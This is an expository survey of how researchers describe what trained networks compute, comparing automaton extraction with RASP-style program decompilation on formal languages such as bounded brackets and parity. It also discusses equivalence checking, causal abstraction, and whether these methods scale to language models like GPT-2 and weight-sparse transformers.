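Balanced brackets nested at most four deep illustrate the difference, with "a" as the opening bracket and "b" as the closing one. The DFA has five states, 0 to 4, for the number of open brackets, and a sixth state, reject, for strings that have closed too many brackets or opened a fifth level. It starts in 0, which is also its only accepting state, and it never leaves reject. On "aabb" it goes from 0 to 1, 2, 1 and back to 0, so it accepts.

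Huang and colleagues decompiled a one-layer network for the same language into four lines:

```
a1      = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
new_a1  = element_wise_op(a1)
logits1 = project(inp=new_a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = sigmoid(logits1)
```

The first line averages the token codes, so `a1` holds the shares of BOS, "a" and "b" among the tokens so far. The second line compares these shares:

```
"a" may follow if     share(a) − share(b) < 4 · share(BOS)
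"b" may follow if     share(a) > share(b)
the string may end if share(a) = share(b)
```

BOS occurs exactly once, so its share is the amount any single token contributes, and this share is the unit for converting shares into counts. The sigmoid in the last line makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each symbol, since more than one may be allowed.

| Read so far | State of the DFA | Shares of BOS, a, b | (a − b) / BOS | Allowed next |
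|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | a, end |
| a | 1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1 | a, b |
| aa | 2 | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 2 | a, b |
| aab | 1 | 1/4, 2/4, 1/4 | 1 | a, b |
| aabb | 0 | 1/5, 2/5, 2/5 | 0 | a, end |

The fourth column always equals the DFA's state, but no variable in the program contains it. The prefixes "a" and "aab" lead to the same DFA state, yet `a1` differs between them. The predictions don't contain the state either, because the allowed symbols are the same at depths 1, 2 and 3. The program also doesn't pass results from one position to the next. If we overwrite `a1` after "aa", the prediction at that position may change, but the next prediction stays the same because the program computes it by averaging the original tokens again. Overwriting the DFA's state would affect everything that follows.

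The program also has no reject state. Huang and colleagues trained the network only on valid strings, so it never had to process a string that had already gone wrong. By the thresholds above, "a" may follow "abb", and "abba" may end because it contains as many opening as closing brackets. To reject "abba", we have to check each symbol against the prediction before it. The third symbol fails this check, since only "a" or the end may follow "ab". The DFA records such a failure in its reject state, but with the program, the person or procedure doing the checking has to record it.

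Length also affects the two descriptions differently. The DFA makes the same transitions after 100 symbols as after two. In the program, however, the BOS share falls to 1/101 after 100 symbols, so the MLP must distinguish a difference of 2/101 from one of 4/101 to determine whether another bracket may open. (After an even number of symbols, the depth is always even.) The trained network was right on every test string of up to 100 symbols, and on 98.3% of those with 101 to 150. Shrinking differences between the shares may be one reason for the errors, though Huang and colleagues didn't test this.

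Changing the depth limit from four to 12 adds eight states to the DFA. In an ideal program, it would only change the number 4 to 12, but the trained networks differed in other ways. Huang and colleagues' program for depth 12 has 14 lines, and one of its MLPs partly corrects another's mistakes. Their program for depth two has nine lines, more than the one for depth four, and its attention head weights opening and closing brackets unequally. The automata for the three languages differ only in their number of states, so they could not show these differences between the networks.

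### How a few layers can replace many steps

A transformer could imitate an automaton by using one layer for each transition, in order, but a string of 100 symbols would then need 100 layers. Liu and colleagues studied what they call shortcuts, which compute an automaton's states with far fewer layers than there are symbols.

Their most general shortcut treats each symbol as a function from states to states. For the bracket automaton, with R for reject:

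| Starting state | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | R | R |
| After b | R | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | R |
| After aa | 2 | 3 | 4 | R | R | R |
| After bb | R | R | 0 | 1 | 2 | R |
| After aabb | 0 | 1 | 2 | R | R | R |

We can get the row for "aa" by applying "a" twice and work out "bb" at the same time, because neither depends on the other. Combining those two rows gives the row for "aabb", whose first entry is the answer. Each round doubles the length of the pieces, so four symbols take two rounds and 100 symbols take seven. A transformer that works this way has functions rather than states at its intermediate layers, and it starts on the third and fourth symbols without first finding the state after the second.

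Liu and colleagues proved that such a shortcut exists for every semiautomaton with finitely many states. The number of layers grows with the logarithm of the string's length, and the network's width is polynomial in the number of states. They use a separate network for each length, so the result does not provide one set of weights that works for all strings.

Many automata have even shallower shortcuts, in which the number of layers doesn't depend on the input's length. These exist for all "solvable" semiautomata, a large class that excludes those whose transitions can produce, for example, every permutation of five objects. The proof uses the Krohn–Rhodes theorem to break such an automaton into counters that wrap around and memory cells that can be reset, each of which one transformer layer can handle. The width in this construction can be extremely large even for a modest number of states.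 The result shows that a shortcut exists but gives little guidance about what a trained network does.

Liu and colleagues studied a more specific case, a walker on a row of cells with a wall at each end. A step into a wall has no effect, so subtracting the left steps from the right steps doesn't give the walker's position. Subtraction does work for valid bracket strings, which never hit a wall. Their two-layer solution finds the last wall the walker touched, but it needs an extra operation called max-pooling. In a network trained on this task, they also found attention heads that pick out the moments when the walker was at a wall, which suggests that training can find a similar method.

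Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2-like networks of 1 to 16 layers on 19 semiautomata, using strings of 100 symbols. For every task, at least one network was over 99% accurate on new strings of the same length and kind. These figures are the best of 20 training runs, and training was unstable. They don't claim that the networks implement the constructions in their proofs. But even 16 layers are too few to make 100 transitions one after another, so the networks must have skipped steps somehow.

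### Why parity is hard for a transformer

The DFA for parity needs two states. At a fixed length, a transformer can also compute parity in a single layer by counting the 1s, as the RASP program for "1 0 1" does. The weakness of this method is that the MLP has to give the right answer for every possible total.

Liu and colleagues tested whether trained networks had this weakness. A random string of 100 bits rarely has fewer than 35 or more than 65 1s, so training on such strings includes very few examples with other totals. The transformers became less accurate when the researchers changed the proportion of 1s, and made more errors on totals that were rare in training. Accuracy also fell sharply on longer strings. Randomly shifting the position codes during training helped but didn't solve the problem. An LSTM made no errors in any of these tests, as expected of a network that tracks only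 whether the total is even or odd.

Stronger limits apply if a single transformer must be correct on inputs of every length. Transformers with unique hard attention recognise exactly the star-free languages if their only information about positions comes from masking, which restricts a head to earlier or later positions. Parity is not star-free, so no such transformer can recognise it, however many layers it has. Bergsträßer and colleagues note that limits of this kind also apply to softmax attention with fixed precision.

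The condition on positions matters in practice. The language of strings consisting of an even number of a's is also not star-free, but recognizing it only requires checking whether the string's length is even, and a position code can supply that information. Huang and colleagues' network solved it this way and still had perfect accuracy at 150 symbols.

The BERT models in *Automata Extraction from Transformers* show a similar pattern. They learned to recognise binary numbers divisible by 2 or 4, which depends only on the last one or two digits. For divisibility by 3 or 5, where every digit matters, they got about half the strings right. They did no better on parity, at 50.13%. (The automaton that matched the parity model on 99.63% of strings therefore can't have been the correct two-state machine, so string length does not explain that odd result.)

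Liu and colleagues proved that no transformer with a fixed number of layers can simulate a non-solvable automaton at all input lengths, if its width grows at most polynomially with the length and its precision at most logarithmically. The proof assumes the widely believed but unproven conjecture that fixed-depth circuits with counting gates are weaker than logarithmic-depth circuits. This limit doesn't apply to parity, which is solvable. Transformers can represent parity if they have enough precision for exact counts, but they have trouble learning a version that works on totals not seen in training.

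### How much larger an automaton can be

If a transformer's language is regular, an automaton can describe its behaviour, but it may be too large to be useful. Bergsträßer and colleagues proved how large the automaton can get for transformers with unique hard attention, fixed precision, and no positional information except what masking provides.

A simplified version of their construction uses strings that list every value of a binary counter in order. For a four-bit counter, the rows are 0000, 0001, 0010 and so on up to 1111. Each bit has its column number next to it. To check a bit, a transformer attends to the previous bit with the same column number, directly above it, and tests whether the change is allowed. It can check all positions in parallel. The actual construction encodes the steps of a Turing machine, so that each check involves only neighbouring entries.

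An automaton can't look back at earlier input, so when it starts a new row, its state has to record the whole previous row. A four-bit row has 16 possible values, and a row of 2^n bits has 2^(2^n). A column number in the longer row takes only n bits, so the size of the transformer that does the checking is polynomial in n.

The proof itself uses the length of the shortest accepted string. The transformer accepts only complete runs of the counter, which have at least 2^(2^n) symbols. An automaton that accepts any string at all must accept one with fewer symbols than it has states, because otherwise the path to acceptance would visit some state twice and we could cut out the loop. It therefore needs more than 2^(2^n) states. An RNN with fixed precision is an automaton with at most 2^(kD) states, so its state must contain more than 2^n bits:

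| n | States an automaton needs (more than) | Bits of state an RNN needs (more than) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 256 | 8 |
| 5 | about 4.3 billion | 32 |
| 10 | about 10^308 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 2^1,048,576 | about 1 million |

An RNN with 1,024 bits of state is easy to build, so its disadvantage becomes serious only for larger n, whereas the automaton is already unreadable at n = 5.

These figures come from languages designed to favour transformers. Nobody has shown that training would find such a transformer, and Bergsträßer and colleagues leave the size comparison for softmax attention to future work. They also prove that every transformer of the kind they study has an equivalent automaton of at most doubly exponential size. A transformer isn't always smaller than the equivalent automaton. The best translation they give from an automaton for a star-free language into a transformer can increase the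 size exponentially.

A program for a trained network may also be long. But the result shows that the number of an automaton's states can be a very poor measure of how complicated a transformer's method is, because attention can retrieve information from the string when needed, whereas an automaton must have stored it already.

### The same languages, tried with both methods

Researchers have tried automaton extraction and decompilation on some of the same languages, but with different networks. For BERT, the table gives the network's accuracy and its agreement with the extracted automaton. For the GPT-2-style networks, it gives the accuracy on strings of 101 to 150 symbols and whether decompilation succeeded.

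| Language | BERT accuracy | BERT and automaton agree | GPT-2-style accuracy | Decompiled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No three 0s in a row (Tomita 4) | 100% | 100% | 100% | No |
| "abab" repeated | 100% | 100% | 100% | No |
| Even number of a's, no other symbols | 100% | 100% | 100% | Yes |
| Brackets at most four deep | 95.57% | 95.36% | 98.3% | Yes |
| 0s minus 1s divisible by three (Tomita 6) | 50.17% | 76.03% | 2.3% | No |

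In the first row, BERT's automaton for Tomita 4 is exactly right, while Huang and colleagues could not decompile a network that made no errors on the same language. The decompilation failed at the linear replacement of layer normalisation, so this network may still use a short program that the method could not recover. Such a program is easy to write because it only has to look up the last two symbols, and a 0 may come next unless both were 0.

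The two methods also had to meet different standards. An extracted automaton only has to classify each string as BERT does, while a D-RASP program has to match the network at every position, and its lines have to come from the network's components. An automaton might have been easy to extract from the GPT-2-style network, and a program for BERT might have been as hard to find as one for that network.

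The comparison is also weaker because the two kinds of network were solving different problems, even on the same language. The BERT models classified whole strings, including invalid ones, so their training favored learning something equivalent to a reject state. The GPT-2-style networks only predicted the next symbols of valid strings. A fair test would apply both methods to the same trained network, then intervene on it to find out whether it follows the steps of the extracted automaton or those of the extracted program.

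In the bracket row, the automaton extracted from BERT is correct for the language, but BERT was right on only 95.57% of strings. The automaton therefore disagrees with BERT about as often as BERT is wrong. The extraction recovered the language but missed the network's errors, much as Omlin and Giles's automata did for RNNs in the 1990s.

### When a transformer does keep a state

A transformer's vectors can also contain the automaton's state, which makes the contrast between the architectures less sharp. Liu and colleagues trained their networks to output the state at every position, so a network that succeeds must represent it by the last layer. In the taxi experiments of Vafa and colleagues, a simple classifier could recover the current intersection from the last layer, although nobody had trained the transformers to output it.

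Finding the state in this way doesn't show that the network uses it to compute the next state. A shortcut can compute each position's state directly from the symbols, so the states are readable but have no effect on later positions. To show that the network updates its state as an automaton does, we would have to overwrite the state at one position and see the later states change. A single pass can make only a limited number of these updates in sequence, because each one needs at least one more layer.

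Chain of thought removes this limit. The model writes out intermediate results, which then become part of its input. To find the parity of "1 0 1", it could write "odd" after the first symbol, "odd" after the second and "even" after the third. To write the third result, it needs only the second result and the third symbol. The transformer goes through its layers once per symbol, and the text it has written serves as its state.

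Liu and colleagues trained transformers to work in this way, with attention biased towards recent positions. These networks had perfect accuracy on the parity tests that ordinary transformers had failed, including those with longer strings and unusual proportions of 1s. The limit for non-solvable automata doesn't apply to them, since the number of sequential steps grows with the length of the string. But they are slower, because they no longer process all the symbols in parallel.

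This is good evidence that the architecture can support a step-by-step solution, but weaker evidence that transformers learn one without guidance. Training had to include written steps to produce such a solution. Without them, the networks learned shortcuts that failed on unfamiliar strings.

An automaton can again describe the mechanism as well as the behaviour if the network works step by step, writing down each result. If we changed the second written result for "1 0 1" from "odd" to "even", the third should change from "even" to "odd", as the two-state machine predicts. The automaton would still leave out how the network computes each result from the previous one. Attention has to find the latest result and the next symbol, and an MLP has to combine them, so a complete description would also need a short program for that step.

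## How a description is checked, and whether only one passes

We can check whether a description matches a network's outputs by comparing the two on a sample of inputs, searching for an input where they differ, or proving that there isn't one. These checks don't test whether the network follows the steps in the description. To test that, we have to change values inside the network and see whether its output changes as the description predicts.

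### What a sample can miss

Suppose a description and a network disagree on a fraction p of inputs. The chance that they agree on all of n independent random inputs is (1 − p)^n. To find out how large p could be without making such a result surprising, we set this chance to 5%:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n
```

If a description and the model agree on all n test inputs, their disagreement rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Lowering this limit to one in a million would require three million inputs. Muškardin and colleagues' 18-state automaton, which has an error rate of 0.0002%, would pass a test on 1,000 inputs about 99.8% of the time.

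The limit holds only for inputs from the same distribution as the sample. A network for the parity of 100 bits might be right whenever the string contains 35 to 65 ones and wrong otherwise. Only about 0.18% of uniformly random strings fall outside this range, so a sample of 1,000 has a one in six chance of containing none of them. The network would then agree with the two-state parity machine on every string in the sample. But if each bit is a one with probability 20%, almost every string has fewer than 35 ones, and the network is almost always wrong.

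The limit is also too low if we used the same sample to choose the description. With 1,000 candidates, at least one bad description is much more likely to pass by luck, so the limit rises to about 10/n.

### Searching for a counterexample

A single input on which the description and the network differ refutes exact equivalence. A targeted search, such as the one Weiss and colleagues guide with a second automaton, can find such inputs much faster than random sampling. A search that finds none proves equivalence only if it covered every case that matters.

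We can check whether two DFAs agree on every string. As they read a string together, they are always in some pair of states. The bracket automaton with a depth limit of four has six states and the one with a limit of 12 has 14, so there are at most 84 pairs. If the two disagree on any string, they disagree on one of fewer than 84 symbols, because we can cut out any part of a longer string that returns them to the same pair. The shortest string on which they disagree is "aaaaabbbbb", one of 1,024 strings of that length.

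Proving equivalence is therefore closely related to knowing how long the shortest counterexample could be. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) shows that an algorithm can decide equivalence for a class of descriptions exactly when we can compute such a length limit from their size. (This assumes that we can always tell whether a description accepts a given string.)

### Exact equivalence for recurrent networks

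No such limit exists for RNNs whose state values can have any number of digits. In *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers*, Chen, Gilroy and colleagues (2017) studied one-layer RNNs that use max(0, ·) and assign a probability to every string, and proved that no algorithm can decide whether two of them are equivalent.

The proof uses an RNN that simulates a computer program in its state, one step per symbol, where the only symbol is "a". While the program is running, the RNN gives probability 1/2 to another "a" and 1/2 to the end of the string. If the program halts, the probability of the end rises to 0.73 at that step. A second RNN always gives 1/2 to each. The two networks are equivalent exactly when the program runs forever, and no algorithm can decide that for every program. The same construction shows that no algorithm can always find the smallest equivalent RNN,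 because the first network can be reduced to one with no neurons if the program never halts.

The result also holds when an automaton replaces the second network. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, used a probabilistic automaton with a single state, so even a very short description may be impossible to verify. No algorithm can compute a distance between the network and the automaton either, because checking whether that distance is zero would decide whether they are equivalent.

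Marzouk and de la Higuera leave open whether an algorithm can decide if a DFA accepts exactly the strings to which an RNN gives at least some threshold probability. For these networks, the answer seems to be no, because of another of Chen and colleagues' constructions. It turns a program into a network in which some string has a probability of at least 0.25 if the program halts, and every string has a probability below 0.12 if it doesn't. With a threshold of 0.2, the network is equivalent to the DFA that rejects every string if the program runs forever, and not otherwise, so an algorithm that could check this equivalence would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

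Limiting strings to length m makes equivalence decidable, because we can run both machines on every string up to that length. Marzouk and de la Higuera proved that deciding it still takes exponential time in the worst case, even with only one symbol, when there are just m + 1 strings to check. The time is exponential in the number of digits of m. If m has 20 digits, for example, nobody could run a network for m steps.

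A weaker question is whether the network and a probabilistic automaton ever differ by more than some amount c on the probability of a string. An algorithm can decide this for strings of any length if the network's probabilities add up to 1 over all finite strings. It compares the two probabilities string by string until the strings it has covered account for more than 1 − c of the total probability in both machines. Each remaining string then has a probability below c in both, so the two probabilities can't differ by more than c. However, Chen and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide whether an RNN's probabilities add up to 1.

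With fixed precision, we could in principle compare an RNN with an extracted automaton one pair of states at a time, but a network of modest size can have up to 2^1600 states, so the comparison might never finish.

### Exact equivalence for transformers

For transformers, researchers have mostly studied whether a network accepts any string. This is no harder than checking equivalence, since we could answer it by comparing the network with a DFA that rejects every string. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) explains that many practical checks contain the same problem. For example, to verify that a network accepts only inputs in a certain format, we have to show that it accepts no input that breaks the format.

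They proved the problem undecidable for transformers with hardmax attention, which divides its weight equally among the highest-scoring positions. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) and *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) found similar limits for softmax attention. Bergsträßer and colleagues settled the case of unique hard attention.

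| Attention | Precision | Input length | Can an algorithm decide whether the network accepts anything? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardmax, with detailed position codes | Unlimited, or growing with the logarithm of the length | Any | No | Sälzer and colleagues (2024) |
| Softmax, two layers, no position codes or masking | Unlimited | Any | No | Sälzer and colleagues (2025) |
| Softmax, two layers | Fixed, except inside attention | Any | No | Yang and colleagues |
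| Unique hard, with masking only | Unlimited or fixed | Any | Yes, but EXPSPACE-complete | Bergsträßer and colleagues |
| Softmax or hardmax | Fixed everywhere | Any | Yes, but NEXPTIME-hard | Sälzer and colleagues (2024) |
| Hardmax, with detailed position codes | Unlimited | At most n | Yes, but NP-complete or NEXPTIME-complete, depending on how we write n | Sälzer and colleagues (2024) |

The class names in the last three rows mean that every known algorithm takes at least exponential time in the worst case. For unique hard attention, Bergsträßer and colleagues proved that comparing two transformers is also EXPSPACE-complete. Comparing two DFAs takes only polynomial time.

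It may seem odd that two layers are enough to make a problem undecidable. Yang and colleagues show how this happens with C-RASP, the dialect whose programs count symbols and compare the counts. A C-RASP program can check a multiplication without doing one. For 2 × 3 = 6, take the string

```
xx zzyZZY zzyZZY zzyZZY
```

without the spaces. It has two x's, three y's and six z's. The capital letters are extra symbols that help with the check. At every y, the program checks that the number of z's minus the number of Z's equals the number of x's. At every Y, it checks that there are as many z's as Z's. With a few more rules about the order of the symbols, these checks force every block of z's to be as long as the block of x's, so the number of z's has to be the product.

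Joining such strings together lets a C-RASP program check any given polynomial equation. The program accepts some string exactly when the equation has a solution in whole numbers. Matiyasevich proved that no algorithm can decide whether such a solution exists, so no algorithm can decide whether a C-RASP program accepts any string, or whether two programs are equivalent. The same is true of the transformers in the third row, because they recognise the same languages as C-RASP programs.

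Rounding inside attention removes the problem, because the network can then count only up to some threshold. If two such networks differ, they differ on a string whose length is at most exponential in their size. This guarantee is still weak, because a one-layer transformer with p bits of precision can recognise the strings with at least 2^p a's. For p = 16, a description saying that the network rejects everything would be right about every string of fewer than 65,536 symbols. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* gives a much lower limit for one-layer C-RASP programs, which grows with the square of the largest constant.

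All these results concern the worst case, so they don't rule out a proof about a particular network. The mod-113 transformer has only 12,769 possible inputs, so we can run all of them. For larger domains, the compact proofs of Gross and colleagues use the description to avoid running every input, but they guarantee only a minimum accuracy.

### Testing the steps

Researchers test the mechanism by swapping internal values between runs. Suppose a network reads four symbols and answers "yes" if the first two are equal and the last two are equal, or if neither pair is. One possible description is

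```
left   = (first == second)
right  = (third == fourth)
answer = (left == right)
```

For "p p q r", `left` is true and `right` is false, so the answer is "no". For "s t u u", `left` is false. If we put this value of `left` into the first run, both variables are false and the answer becomes "yes". In the network, we copy the part of the vector that supposedly holds `left` from the run on "s t u u" into the run on "p p q r", and check whether the network's answer also changes to "yes".

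The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that give the predicted result. The description is a causal abstraction of the network if every possible intervention on the description has the same effect as the corresponding intervention on the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) sets out this definition and the role of the alignment map. Networks often spread a variable over many neurons, so the alignment map converts the network's vector into new coordinates. We then swap the coordinates that belong to the variable and convert the vector back.

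Causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research, tests swaps that should make no difference if the description is right. In the example, `left` is true for both "p p q r" and "s s t t", so exchanging the corresponding parts of the two vectors should not change the answer. Causal scrubbing makes many such replacements at random. It also replaces everything the description leaves out with values from unrelated inputs. If the network's performance drops, the description is missing something. However, if a description treats every detail of the input as relevant, it allows no replacements, so it passes automatically.

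### More than one description can pass

The two neurons of the hand-built RNN for "even number of 1s" show how different descriptions can pass. After two symbols, the neurons have these values:

| Input | u | v | Is either symbol 1? | Are both 1? | Number of 1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | No | No | 0 |
| 01 or 10 | 1 | 0 | Yes | No | 1 |
| 11 | 2 | 1 | Yes | Yes | 2 |

The network's output is u − 2v, and we read anything above 1/2 as "odd". One description is that the network works out whether either symbol is 1 (stored in u) and whether both are (stored in v), then answers "odd" if only the first is true. This description passes every swap. For example, if we run the network on "11" and replace v with its value from "00", the output becomes 2, which means "odd", as predicted. Another description is that u and v together store the number of 1s, and the network then checks whether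 this number is odd. This description also passes every test if we replace u and v together.

These two descriptions may be compatible, since one could be a coarser version of the other. Méloux and colleagues looked for explanations that conflict, with different algorithms or with the same algorithm in different places. Their XOR network has two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough to try every possible group of neurons. They tested two common strategies. The first starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the network. Two algorithms passed the intervention test, each in several places. The second starts with a circuit that reproduces the network's outputs and then interprets its neurons. Many circuits made no errors, and a single circuit had several valid interpretations.

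Sutter and colleagues proved a much more general result. If the alignment map can be any invertible function, then any network can be matched to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions, because the map itself performs the computation that the description attributes to the network. One assumption is that different inputs always produce different internal vectors, and another is that the internal vectors can lead to every possible output. Roughly, the first lets the map recover the whole input from a vector and compute the algorithm's variables, and the second lets it convert the result of a swap into a vector that produces the required answer.

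Their experiments show that this can happen in practice. They used Pythia language models and a task in which the model has to name the right person, such as "Mary" after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". With a sufficiently flexible map, accuracy on swaps reached 100% for untrained models with random weights. The smallest trained models, which can't do the task, also matched the algorithm. In the task with two pairs of symbols, flexible maps scored over 80% on random networks. Earlier work had found the first layer easier to match to the algorithm than later ones, but this difference disappeared with flexible maps.

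Looking at individual parts of a network can also mislead. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) studies two-layer transformers that process balanced brackets of several types. The trained networks' attention typically didn't pick out the most recent bracket still open, the pattern we might expect from the textbook method of keeping a stack of open brackets. For networks with a very simple first layer, the paper proves that a "balance" condition on attention is necessary and sufficient for optimal predictions at every length. Roughly, matched brackets have to cancel out, because they don't affect which bracket must close next. Many attention patterns meet this condition, including some that don't resemble a stack.

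So an attention pattern that looks like a stack isn't good evidence that the network uses one, and a pattern that looks meaningless may be part of a correct solution. Similarly, we can learn little from the uniform attention in Huang and colleagues' program for brackets nested four deep unless we also look at the MLP.

### Narrowing the choice

Most researchers already allow only linear alignment maps, which avoids the problem that Sutter and colleagues describe because the theorem no longer applies. The restriction still needs a justification, however. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that critics have called linear maps both too permissive and too restrictive. For example, small RNNs trained to repeat sequences store the sequences in a non-linear form that a linear map would miss. The paper reports no known case of a pretrained large language model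 representing a causal variable non-linearly, so the restriction may matter little in practice. But this is weak reassurance, because researchers who search with linear maps are unlikely to find non-linear variables.

A restricted map also doesn't guarantee a unique description. Méloux and colleagues matched variables directly to groups of neurons, without first converting the vectors into new coordinates, and still found conflicting explanations.

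Sutter and colleagues' results suggest repeating the search on a network with random weights as a control. If the description fits that network equally well, its success reflects the map and not what the network learned. They also found that simpler maps were enough to match the algorithm as training progressed. This suggests counting the map as part of the description and preferring the shortest combination. A map that computes the algorithm's variables itself would then make the combination much longer. But Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much extra complexity a gain in accuracy justifies.

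Several descriptions of about the same length may remain even if we prefer short ones. But *Contravariance Theory* (2026) argues that minimal networks that solve hard tasks must be alike internally as well as in their outputs, apart from changes of coordinates that have no effect. It's unclear how much this helps with ordinary trained networks, which are rarely minimal. Huang and colleagues found that ten networks for the most frequent character all gave the same program, which is encouraging, but the extraction method may account for some of the consistency.

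Requiring a complete description also rules out some alternatives. If several circuits in a network can each produce the answer, a description of only one of them is incomplete. But the requirement doesn't help when one circuit has several interpretations.

Méloux and colleagues also consider accepting more than one explanation, as long as each predicts the network's behaviour or lets us control it. Which description is better then depends on what we want to do. For the two neurons above, counting the 1s is enough to predict the output, but to know what happens when v alone changes, we need the description that gives v its own meaning.

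## Whether the methods reach language models

Nearly all the networks described so far learned a single small task. A language model learns an enormous number of tasks, and Huang and colleagues think a simple RASP program is unlikely to express a whole language model because the training text is so varied. They suggest looking for sub-programs inside the model. Researchers have made progress on several obstacles that come from the methods. The knowledge a language model stores is a different kind of obstacle, since much of it may have no short description.

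### Paths and layer normalisation

The number of paths in an exact D-RASP program grows exponentially with depth. The language model GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Its program would have about 10^26 lines, by the same count that gave 331,700 for a four-layer network. Many of those lines would also be huge. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so a selector that compares tokens with tokens needs a matrix of 2.5 billion entries, about 20 times the number of weights in the whole network.

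These figures may not matter much in practice, because the method prunes connections between whole components before writing out any paths, and GPT-2 Small has only 144 heads and 12 MLPs. The length of the final program depends on how many connections remain. Most might be unnecessary for a narrow task, but perhaps very few are unnecessary across all the text a language model can process. Huang and colleagues leave testing this to future work. Their method also requires the position codes that GPT-2 uses, and most newer language models represent positions differently.

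Layer normalisation is the obstacle researchers have come closest to removing. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) replaced its division by the standard deviation with scaling by a constant, as Huang and colleagues' method requires. They did this in all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Replacing every division at once ruins the model, so they replaced one at a time and fine-tuned the model in between. They also penalised differences in standard deviation between positions, so that one constant would suit them all.

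The table gives the loss on OpenWebText, the fine-tuning text, and on the Pile, a broader collection filtered to remove sequences with tokens that never occur in OpenWebText. The baseline is an equally fine-tuned model for OpenWebText and the original model for the Pile.

| Model | OpenWebText, with normalisation | OpenWebText, without | Filtered Pile, with normalisation | Filtered Pile, without |
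|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 2.790 | 2.876 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.539 | 2.635 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.435 | 2.516 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.374 | 2.399 |

For GPT-2 XL, the loss rises by 0.025 on both, so the model typically assigns the correct next token about 2.5% less probability than before. Further fine-tuning did not eliminate this increase.

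On the unfiltered Pile, however, the average loss of GPT-2 XL rose from 2.44 to 130. The median hardly changed, so the increase comes from a few sequences on which the new model is extremely overconfident. A complete description has to cover such rare inputs, even though most users could ignore them, and layer normalisation seems to matter most on some of them.

Removing layer normalisation makes the models easier to analyse. A common method estimates how much each attention head contributes directly to the output by treating layer normalisation as fixed. In GPT-2 Small, these estimates were off by an average of 49% of the true effect, and without layer normalisation they are exact. But attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effects of interventions, did not become noticeably more accurate. Baroni and colleagues say that the fine-tuned models resemble the originals internally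 but advise caution in using one to study the other, so a program extracted from the fine-tuned GPT-2 might not describe the original.

### Features that share dimensions

Superposition makes individual neurons hard to interpret. It appeared in Lindner and colleagues' compressed Tracr models and is probably common in language models. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to prevent it by setting all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero after each training step. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. A neuron with so few connections cannot easily spread a concept over many dimensions.

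Researchers at OpenAI trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 tasks with two possible continuations, such as closing a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still gave the right answer a probability of about 86% with everything outside it frozen at its average value. The nodes of these circuits are single neurons or channels, and the edges are single weights. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers that predict code equally well.

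The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and its algorithm fits in three lines:

```
is_quote = 1 at an opening quotation mark, 0 elsewhere
kind     = positive for a double mark, negative for a single one
answer   = kind, copied from the position where is_quote is 1
```

Two neurons in the first MLP compute `is_quote` and `kind`. A later attention head uses `is_quote` as its key and `kind` as its value.

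Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a second head tests whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. As in Huang and colleagues' program for nested brackets, the average shrinks as the input gets longer, so Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would fail to close long nested lists properly, and it did. They also caused errors by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before a simple list. Longer lists also caused errors in ordinary transformers of similar ability. This is good evidence for the description, because it correctly predicted errors on kinds of input that Gao and colleagues had not used to find the circuit.

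But these descriptions cover only narrow tasks, and the same parts also do other work. The main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses only nine of them. Those of the bracket circuit have 283, and the neurons and channels left out of the simplified account have another 1,217. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines the weights one at a time and finds that 12% to 31% of the nonzero ones each have a single short description. This is a far higher share than in ordinary transformers, but it leaves most of the nonzero weights unexplained.

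Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They consider it infeasible to train or fully interpret a leading language model with this method.

They have therefore started to connect sparse models to ordinary ones by training a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate its internal vectors into those of an ordinary model and back. In one test, they changed the sparse model's value for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model. This made the ordinary model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A similar test with colons at the ends of lines had a weaker effect. Such tests can show that a variable in one model corresponds to something in the other, but not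 that the two models run the same algorithm.

### Accounting for the weights of an existing model

Anthropic's attribution graphs apply directly to production models. The method replaces the MLPs with transcoders, which approximate them using many features, only a few of which are active at a time. For a particular prompt, the graph shows how strongly the active features affect one another and the output.

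The approximation leaves out part of the computation. According to Gao and colleagues, the original method does not fully explain why attention heads attend where they do. It also needs a new graph for each prompt, because the connections between features are too noisy to read in general. Later work has made progress on attention but usually does not find simple circuits, since features are spread across several heads.

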